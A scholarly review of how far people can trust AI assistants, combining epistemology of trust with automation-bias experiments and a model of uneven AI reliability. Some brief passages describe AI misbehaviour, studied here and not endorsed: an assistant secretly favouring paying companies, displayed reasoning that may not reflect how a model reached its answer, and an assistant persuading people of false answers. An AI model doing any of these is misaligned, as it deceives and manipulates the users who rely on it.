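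Checking can also undermine trust. In an example Carter quotes from Wanderer and Townsend, a parent hires a babysitter, then spends the evening out watching her through a hidden camera. Collecting this evidence seems rational, but the parent isn't trusting the babysitter. Carter replies that reflection can improve trust without destroying it, because it is mainly about one's own competence, not the other person's conduct. The reply only partly works, since Ruth has to think about the assistant to judge whether her trust would succeed. But knowing which answers to check is different from checking every answer with the pharmacist, which would leave Ruth with little need for the assistant.

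### Are the errors too hard to predict?

Pritchard also argued that AI systems don't deserve even the kind of trust that people place in objects. Such trust, he held, requires safety, meaning that the object could not easily fail. He imagined a parachute that opens 99% of the time but very nearly jams on every jump. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it. Knowledge requires safety as well. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket has lost, just because the odds were long, is almost certainly right but doesn't know that it has lost. She can know by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which could not easily have got it wrong.

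Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the parachute. It is usually accurate because its training makes accurate answers the default, but it is indifferent to truth and so can easily produce false answers "in surprising ways". Someone who believes something only because it came from such a system therefore doesn't know it. She can still gain knowledge with the system's help if she stays alert to errors and checks its answers.

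This argument treats generative AI as a single source. If wrong answers can turn up anywhere, Ruth can do little except check everything. But if they cluster in failure domains, the assistant might be safe on the question about food and unsafe on the one about the blood thinner. Pritchard's evidence doesn't rule this out, though one of his examples counts against it. An AI system may describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to the human eye, because a few pixels differ. No user could learn to recognise a failure domain like that. How much a user's metacompetence can achieve therefore depends on what proportion of an assistant's errors fall into classes she could recognise.

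Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reached a similarly cautious view by asking how people ordinarily decide whether to believe what they read. They may rely on the authority of the source, but Magnus argued that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people say and no independent connection to the world. They may also judge by style, since people who write like physicists usually learned some physics while picking up the language, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Or they may ask whether the content is plausible. This still helps rule out absurd answers, but in Magnus's view a chatbot doesn't distinguish guessing from asserting, so plausibility gives little reason to believe its answer.

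People also test a source on what they already know. Magnus calls this calibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if the limits of someone else's knowledge exactly matched one's own. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When Magnus asked about the thesis directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. But if Magnus first asked about a better-known related argument, the chatbot could describe that argument well and then write several, often terrible, paragraphs about the thesis. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name contains the correct surnames.

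The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thought that asking several chatbots adds little, and that someone who plans to consult traditional sources has little reason to ask a chatbot.

Some of this is dated, because Magnus's example came from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and the argument about authority is based on the assumption that a chatbot has only words to draw on. Marchal and colleagues describe newer research agents that compare findings across several sources and change course when the findings conflict. Users can often follow the agents' citations too, which is one reason to ask an assistant even when they plan to check the answer. The points about style and about testing a source are less dated. Ruth's assistant writes as fluently about the blood thinner as about food, and she can infer little about a new combination from its good record on her father's old tablets.

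In Carter's terms, people develop their competence in trusting by dealing with other people. When they use an assistant, they are outside the conditions in which that competence works, but the conversation may feel the same. If so, the overconfident Ruth may be the most common of the four. This is a guess that experiments can test.

Magnus accepted that there may be other methods, and that the survey doesn't prove that nobody can ever trust a chatbot. Learning an assistant's failure domains is one such method. But Magnus gave a reason to doubt how long that knowledge would stay correct. Accuracy varies with the system, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the systems, so what Ruth learned about her assistant last month may no longer be true.

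Could she assume that it still is? Carter applies Sosa's idea of background conditions to trust, so that someone who lends money online needn't consider whether hackers have stolen her identity or the world's online banking has crashed. Changes to an assistant don't seem to count as background conditions, because developers make them routinely. Kelp and co-authors proposed a more practical standard for Sosa's athletes, that a risk deserves attention if watching for it is worth the trouble. After an update, Ruth could ask the assistant about a few combinations that a pharmacist has already explained to her. Wrong answers would show that the weakness remained, although she couldn't conclude from a few correct ones that it had gone.

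### Standards for assistants and standards for users

Manzini and colleagues proposed that trust in an assistant is justified when it rests on both competence and alignment. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers need the competence to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to make it serve its users.

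The condition about alignment covers a danger that a list of factual weaknesses would leave out. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend, while it favours flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access. Similarly, Ruth's assistant might be right about what every medicine does and still steer her towards an expensive brand. Manzini and colleagues point out that people who ask an assistant for medical advice may come to expect the kind of commitment a doctor owes to patients, so Ruth may not think to check for this.

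They also distinguish trust in something that is trustworthy from trust that is reasonable on the user's evidence. Ruth's assistant could meet all of their conditions without her knowing. They therefore want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both. They accept that such evidence can indicate trustworthiness but not fully prove it.

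Marchal and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, set out a more detailed standard. They keep alignment as a separate requirement and say that a trustworthy AI agent needs three properties:

- Demonstrable competence includes passing agreed thresholds in each field before widespread release, keeping up with new information, and telling established fact from speculation.
- Falsifiability means that the agent presents its claims in a form that people can check and prove wrong. It should be able to show what evidence it used and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
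- Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of the agent's knowledge, and readiness to revise its conclusions.

They judge these virtues by the agent's behaviour, regardless of its internal states. This avoids the question of whether an AI system can believe anything. Pritchard's argument about interpersonal trust depends on the answer to that question.

For someone in Ruth's position, this is the more useful of the two frameworks. If the assistant told her that two medicines are safe together unless the patient has kidney disease, she would have something specific to check. Honesty about limits also resembles the signalling Jones described. But this standard is hard to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that users may ignore long explanations or become overconfident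 because of them.

Both frameworks come from researchers at Google, which makes AI assistants, and they mainly describe what an assistant and its surroundings should be like. Even if an assistant met every condition in both, Ruth could still trust it with the wrong questions.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, puts more of the responsibility on users. Hila borrows Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge and argues that a language model has something like the animal kind. It can pass on information reliably but has no access to the reasons the information is true. People can have such access, though not for everything, so Hila argues that they should understand the reasons for their beliefs in their own field and keep evaluating the sources they depend on elsewhere. An engineer should be able to justify the standards for a bridge,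 while commuters who cross it have to rely on engineers having applied them.

The duty to keep evaluating sources applies to Ruth, who isn't a pharmacist. It is close to metacompetence, but it requires her to evaluate the source, whereas Carter's second level concerns her own trusting. Hila is also stricter than Carter about reasons, holding that only justification a person can access herself produces knowledge. Carter thinks people can trust aptly with very little of this justification, because what makes them reliable may be unconscious. He requires a coherent view of one's own trust only for convictive trust. His position fits ordinary life better, since many people judge well whom to believe but couldn't explain how.

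Hila doesn't expect individual effort to be enough, and proposes guidance for users, norms promoted by institutions such as libraries, and binding rules that could include legislation. The worry behind these proposals is that people have less incentive to reason through a task themselves as models perform better. Hila infers this from the general tendency to take the easiest route to information, and offers no measurements. If this is right, an improving assistant creates a problem for someone like Ruth, because she will see fewer mistakes and so have fewer chances to learn where the remaining ones are.

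## Automation-bias experiments with operators and professionals

Hila's worry about assistants that seldom fail has a long history. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied people working with machines that are usually right, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Some also tried to help people work better with these machines by warning them, explaining the machine's errors or letting them see the machine fail. Most participants were students, but two studies from 2026 tested pathologists and army cadets.

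### Warnings in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka ran some of the best-known early studies with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In one that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

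Students with the aid had everything they needed to avoid mistakes, but they still made many. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events the aid didn't announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, getting about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with about 84 for students without an aid.

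Too much trust doesn't easily explain these errors. The aid announced 94% of the events, but the students who used it estimated that it announced about 81%. From that underestimate alone, one would expect them to rely on it too little.

A second study tested warnings on 48 people who flew alone and 96 who flew in pairs, all with the aid. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group also learned that people tend to make errors of omission and commission with automated aids, and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 in the "must check" group and 3.84 in the "could check" group. But the warning didn't reduce omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six over the whole study. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction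 made a difference to either type of error.

Perhaps the warning helped with wrong instructions because each instruction could remind people of it. When an aid misses an event, there is no such reminder, and people have to keep watching the gauges to catch it. The third group's training arguably came close to teaching metacompetence, because it was about how people's own reliance goes wrong. It helped, but the group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Motivation may matter as well as knowledge. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, mentions another flight simulation in which making people responsible for accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias.

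Skitka also wanted to know whether people fail to check the gauges or check them and believe the computer anyway. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. They read how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and on average showed no preference for the computer. A scenario about a car produced the same average result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges. The inference is reasonable, but the students had no joystick to handle and didn't have to look for the evidence.

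### The role of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explained such results mainly by attention. In this literature, complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. It appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A student busy with the joystick looks at the gauges less often because the aid seems to be monitoring them. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays a similar part in automation bias. Someone may follow a wrong recommendation because she never looked at the evidence against it or looked without taking it in.

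If they are right, a user can know that an aid makes mistakes and still make the errors, because knowing this doesn't give her more attention to use. The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. "Prevent" must mean "eliminate" here, since Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions.

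Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish accounts that treat the bias as a mental shortcut from accounts that treat it as excessive trust. A warning designed to lower trust will help much only if excessive trust is the cause. Skitka's students underrated their aid and followed it anyway, which fits the shortcut account better.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

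In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested how explaining an automated aid's errors affects people's trust in it. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid that gave its own answer. The students thought well of the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted.

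This result is awkward for the idea that people who know about a system's failures will use it better. Explaining a mistake can make it look like an understandable exception. That helps keep people from giving up on a good aid after one bad answer, but it also adds to overreliance on a poor one.

An explanation presumably also improves discrimination only if the user can recognise the conditions it describes. Suppose Ruth learned that her assistant makes mistakes about combinations of medicines because it has seen few reports of the rarer ones. She might find its mistakes more forgivable, but she would be no better at spotting those mistakes unless she could tell which combinations were rare.

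### Letting trainees see the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They had already spent a session learning to find and fix faults without the aid.

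The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters gave them feedback so that they would notice the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. The fault was also missed by 80% of the students who had only heard that the aid might fail, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22.2% of the first group and 18.2% of the second missed it too. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the special training. The groups were very small, though, and 18.2% is two people out of eleven.

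The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The two groups did equally badly, so seeing missed alarms had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The students who had seen missed alarms also looked up more information when everything seemed normal, about 19 items a minute compared with 14 for the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did.

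An earlier experiment by the same research group, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't look around more when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust one function of the aid and kept trusting the other. Lee and See called this functional specificity. It is usually good, but it also means that experiencing one kind of failure may not protect people against another. However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another.

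Both groups received a general warning, but only one learned how the aid would fail, so the comparison doesn't quite show that people learn better from experience than from words. Telling participants that the aid sometimes misses faults altogether might have had some of the same effect, but no group was told this.

Bahner and colleagues also give a reason to qualify Skitka's conclusion that people simply don't check. Most students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings, but a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. They may not have taken the readings in, or they may have decided that the aid was more likely to be right.

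### Doctors in training and working pathologists

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree, who prescribed medicines with software that was supposed to flag errors. When the software worked, they missed 38% to 47% fewer prescribing errors than with no software, depending on the complexity of the case and on interruptions. When it failed to flag errors, they missed 25% to 33% more than with no software. They also accepted 52% to 66% of false alarms.

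The 28 participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) were further along in their careers. All worked with pathology samples, and 15 had more than fifteen years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a routine task that is hard to do by eye. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, this time with a real AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

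On average, the AI advice brought the experts closer to the correct percentage of tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert had moved to the AI's side of that line. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected a mistake, but 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

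The paper's figure of 7% for automation bias comes from the 38 cases. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the error couldn't occur in the others. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

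The study also measured anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has seen to pull her own estimate towards it. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Using a statistical model based on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. For example, if a pathologist first estimates 20%, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and moves 44% of the way towards it, she ends up at about 29%. This takes her past the threshold for sequencing, even though she hasn't fully adopted the AI's estimate.

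Anchoring of this sort can be reasonable, since it makes sense to average two independent estimates that are about equally good. Worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less than when it was good, which suggests that they had some ability to tell the difference.

Time pressure raised the weight pathologists gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 reversals from right to wrong with the countdown and 19 without it, but the wrong answers were off by an average of about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but the lower weight alone doesn't show whether they were better at rejecting bad advice or just more stubborn.

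### Is accepting too much the main problem?

Most of these experiments looked for people accepting bad advice, so it isn't surprising that they found it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also counted how often people rejected good advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had also been to university. Participants saw ten aircraft for a few seconds each and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

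Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. By their count, rejecting right advice was a much more common error in both groups, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

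This count is weaker evidence than it looks that underreliance is the bigger problem. It treats everyone who kept their first answer after right advice as having rejected the advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. The 516 trials analysed for cadets are about as many as all the easy trials with AI advice, so the analysis can't have left out the ones in which cadet and AI agreed from the start.

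Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right. If they did as well in the experiment, and half of the advice was right, then about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were cases where they agreed with the advice. That leaves about 30 real rejections, not many more than the 20 times they followed wrong advice. Members of the public got only 52% of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing. For them, the same calculation leaves about 300 real rejections, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. So underreliance was probably the more common error among the public, but it is unclear which error was more common among cadets.

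It is also debatable whether rejecting this advice was an error of judgement. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so on a question with two possible answers it was no better than a coin toss. Guo and colleagues' objection applies here, because a person can only act on how likely the advice is to be right. The participants couldn't know that the advice was no better than chance, and some had read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing". Cadets switched more often after reading this than after reading that testing was still going on (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but this couldn't make them more accurate, because the advice was equally unreliable either way.

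The study is more convincing on the difference between trust and reliance. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Across the whole sample, trust scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cause.

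Other studies also find that people reject good advice. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people two advisers for an X-ray screening task, one automated and one supposedly human, and found that people underused both. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people working with a highly reliable aid usually do better than they would alone but worse than the aid would alone. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

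Overreliance is therefore not always the main problem. A person who is nearly guessing loses more by ignoring a good adviser than by trusting it too much, so a warning that made her more suspicious would do harm. Following the adviser is the greater risk for someone who is already better than it is.

### From fixed aids to AI assistants

These experiments could count both kinds of error because the experimenters knew the right answer to every task. In the cockpit and the spacecraft, participants could find it too by checking the aid against their instruments, which took a glance or a few clicks. Ruth has no such instruments at home, and would have to find a pharmacist to check an answer about medicines. If people skip checks that take a second, they will probably skip half-hour checks more often.

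Omissions are also harder to define for an assistant. Skitka had a list of 100 events that the aid should have announced, but nobody has listed everything an assistant ought to bring up, so an experimenter would have trouble counting what it left out. If Ruth asks whether her father should take a new tablet with food, she would certainly want to know that the tablet is dangerous with his blood thinner, but it is less clear whether the assistant should have mentioned it.

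The aids had only one or two functions, while Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its ability to do a wide variety of tasks. If distrust stays with the function that failed, as it did in the spacecraft, users of an assistant would need to see it fail at many different things. An alarm looks different from a diagnosis, but an assistant gives its answers about food and about blood thinners in the same window and the same confident prose, so users might find it harder to keep their distrust specific. They might distrust everything after one bad answer, or treat the bad answer as a fluke.

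Fluency could make automation bias worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation from a language model makes people less likely to work out an alternative, and so more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. The older aids gave only short commands, yet Skitka's student participants still followed most of the wrong ones.

The experimenters also chose every task, and participants received the advice whether they wanted it or not. Ruth decides for herself what to ask the assistant and what to take straight to the pharmacist. Much of her metacompetence would show in that decision, before she had any advice to accept or reject.

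## Experiments on what users judge without being told

People seldom get a list of an AI assistant's weaknesses when they start using it. They have to work out from its answers how far to rely on it, as Ruth would if nobody had warned her about combinations of medicines. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with preregistered hypotheses to test whether people manage this.

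### Learning an assistant's track record

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. Students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The experimenters told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in that conversation.

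In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had been right in all four earlier ones followed it, compared with 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's record made almost no difference to whether students followed it.

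In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, which made switching easy. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others just saw a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer.

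| Source of advice | Students saw the correct answers | Students didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right so far | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong so far | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right so far | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong so far | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so the students treated the two assistants alike rather than preferring the worse one.

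Every switch in the table was a mistake, so the 67% measures overreliance. The assistant's good record made people more willing to give up a right answer. But this wasn't foolish, because even the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time on the initial questions. The students who saw the correct answers had also just learned from that feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had got all four right.

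The 61% rate of following the assistant in the first experiment is harder to defend. The students had seen it get four out of four questions wrong, and afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale. They also had little confidence in their own answers, averaging about 21% on the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Even so, the students' reliance on the assistant clearly did not match their low trust in it.

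### Doubting an answer without doubting its source

The students who saw no correct answers could still partly tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They also said afterwards that the assistant that was always wrong had made more mistakes. But on the last question, they followed both assistants equally often.

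So they had some ability to spot a bad answer, but didn't use what they spotted to judge the assistant. Perhaps they saw each disagreement as an unsettled difference of opinion. If Ruth behaved like this, she might reject one odd answer about her father's tablets and then accept the next one as readily as before.

People's ability to spot bad answers also depended on what they already knew. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an assistant arguing for the truth had almost no advantage over one arguing against it when the person was 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. People probably ask assistants mostly about things they are unsure of, where they are least able to spot bad answers.

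The design may make people look worse at learning than they are. Magnus described how people test a source on what they already know. That couldn't work here, because the assistant agreed with each student in two of the first four conversations regardless of its record, and half of the student's confident answers were wrong. Students therefore couldn't learn anything about the assistant from whether it agreed with them. In a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people did learn how good an adviser was without seeing any correct answers. They were guessing the dates of historical events, and could have recognized a bad adviser from an implausible date, such as 1450 for the American constitution. An accountant who quizzed an assistant about accounting would probably learn more about it than these students did.

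The task was easier than Ruth's in another way. The assistant's accuracy didn't depend on the topic, so the students didn't have to learn which topics it was unreliable on. They only had to learn whether to rely on it at all, but they didn't learn this without feedback.

### Hints and human advisers

The one-line hints were much less persuasive overall than conversations, at 17% compared with 42%. But people who saw the correct answers also took a hint's record into account, and the effect of a good record on switching wasn't significantly smaller for hints than for conversations. These people seem to have learned how often the advice was right in either form, and conversation made it more persuasive.

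Conversation also helped people tell true from false. Students who saw no correct answers accepted the assistant's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students were no better than chance at picking the good ones. Talking with an assistant gave them arguments to examine, and they rejected some of the bad ones, but it also raised the share of false answers they accepted from 32% to 48%.

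The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, using adults recruited online and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. All participants receiving advice saw the correct answers. Nobody told them whether their adviser was a person, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it wasn't. Across all five conversations, including those that began in agreement, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, they came to agree with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 50%.

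A perfect record made people more likely to follow the AI, but not clearly more likely to follow a human adviser. In the last conversation, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the human advisers were other participants who had to defend whatever answer the experimenters assigned to them, often on a subject they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. One said that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A listener could reasonably give such an adviser little credit for having been right. The experiment compared a language model with amateurs, and people might respond differently to an expert such as a pharmacist.

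Jones and colleagues concluded that people rely heavily on AI at first and less once they see it fail, instead of relying on it more as they see it succeed. If that is right, a new user's first task is to find reasons to rely on an assistant less, and for that she needs correct answers from another source.

In the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The finding about expertise fits the distinction between competence and metacompetence, and agrees with what Berger and colleagues found about high and low performers, though here the students judged their own expertise.

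Participants had five short conversations in a single session, with no reward for being right. The assistant argued for false answers because it was instructed to, and it made plainly false statements in 94% of those conversations. An assistant that makes an honest mistake might be less persuasive or back down when challenged, but it might also show no sign of strain.

### Failures on easy tasks

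Feedback lets people notice how often a system fails. They could also notice which tasks it fails on, and failures on easy tasks might alarm them more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to longer ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. For each diagram the experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid for someone who doesn't mind risk is 50 cents multiplied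 by the chance of success.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, those bids would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less after more failures, but only slightly less. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, and may have doubted that they could write them as well as the person in the demonstration.

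The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. They suggest that both patterns were about equally clear to participants, and that people may accept a tool with strange abilities if they can tell what those abilities are.

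An average bid doesn't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might sensibly have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged. That would show good knowledge of a failure domain. The result does suggest that odd failures don't put people off a tool altogether. But the participants watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and then saw the score, which is more information than most users of an assistant ever get.

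### Why users may meet more errors than the average suggests

A user who hasn't found the pattern might rely on an assistant's published average score instead. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* why even an accurate score could mislead her.

In Gans's model, every possible question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together. The assistant knows the correct answers at certain points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer drifts randomly along the line, so the estimates get worse further from a known point. If a question x lies between known points a and b, the expected squared error of the estimate is

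σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so answers are worse in longer gaps.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose that the bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends only a fifth of the walk on the short span and four fifths on the long one, so the average span underfoot is

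0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Questions work the same way. If a tester takes one typical question from each gap, the average squared error is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a user's questions are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, her average is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. Her average is higher for the same assistant because most of her questions fall in the gap where it is weak. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains how a bus company's average bus can be half empty while most passengers ride on crowded ones.

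More generally, if there are λ known points per unit of length, the tester finds an average error of 1/(6λ) and the user meets

(1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. With equal gaps, CV is 0 and the two averages agree. With known points scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and the user meets twice the error that the tester reports. On the bridge CV is 0.6, which makes her average 36% higher.

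The model also puts a value on knowing where the weak gaps are. Using an answer is worth 1 − σ²/q, where q is how much error the user can tolerate, and refusing it is worth 0. The table applies this to the bridge with q = 1.

| What the user does | Share of answers used | Average value per question |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every answer | 100% | −0.13 |
| Refuses every answer | 0% | 0 |
| Knows which gap a question is in, and uses answers from the short one | 20% | 0.13 |
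| Knows the expected error for each question | 43% | 0.24 |

A user who can't tell where the assistant is weak would do better to refuse every answer, even though using them all would seem, from the tester's score, to be worth 1 − 0.83, or 0.17. Even a rough idea of where it is weak makes the assistant worth using. The last user does better still because she also uses answers near the ends of the long gap, where the assistant is close to something it knows.

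A better assistant doesn't necessarily have a more even record. Doubling the number of known points could shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which would halve every average error but leave four fifths of the questions in the longer gap.

How much of this applies to real assistants depends on how testers and users choose their questions. If a tester uses a fair sample of what people ask, the discrepancy disappears. It could reverse, because people may ask mostly about common subjects that the assistant has learned well, while tests often include unusually hard questions. Gans derives the discrepancy from assumptions and doesn't measure it. The case for knowing where errors lie is stronger, since it requires only that errors be uneven and predictable.

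Gans also models how a user could learn the map of an assistant's reliability by checking answers, with each check telling her something about similar questions. After t checks, her greatest remaining uncertainty about any region is at most

4σₙ²γₜ / (t − t₀)

Here σₙ² is the noise in her checks, γₜ is the most she could learn from t checks, and t₀ is the number of checks she needs before her uncertainty falls to the level of the noise. The bound falls faster when her questions vary in fewer ways, because γₜ then grows more slowly.

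The formula sets an upper limit on how much remains unknown, so it guarantees that a systematic learner will do at least this well. It doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster, although Gans calls it a "speed limit" on learning. The systematic learner always checks the region she is least sure of, however risky, and always gets a usable result. Jones and colleagues' students without feedback got no such results, and Ruth has to phone the pharmacist to get each of hers.

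Avoiding weak regions has a drawback too. If Ruth takes every question about combinations to the pharmacist, she won't find out if an update makes the assistant reliable on them. In the model she loses only some convenience, because Gans assumes that updates never make anything worse. Magnus's worry about changing systems suggests that she should also recheck the questions she already relies on the assistant for.

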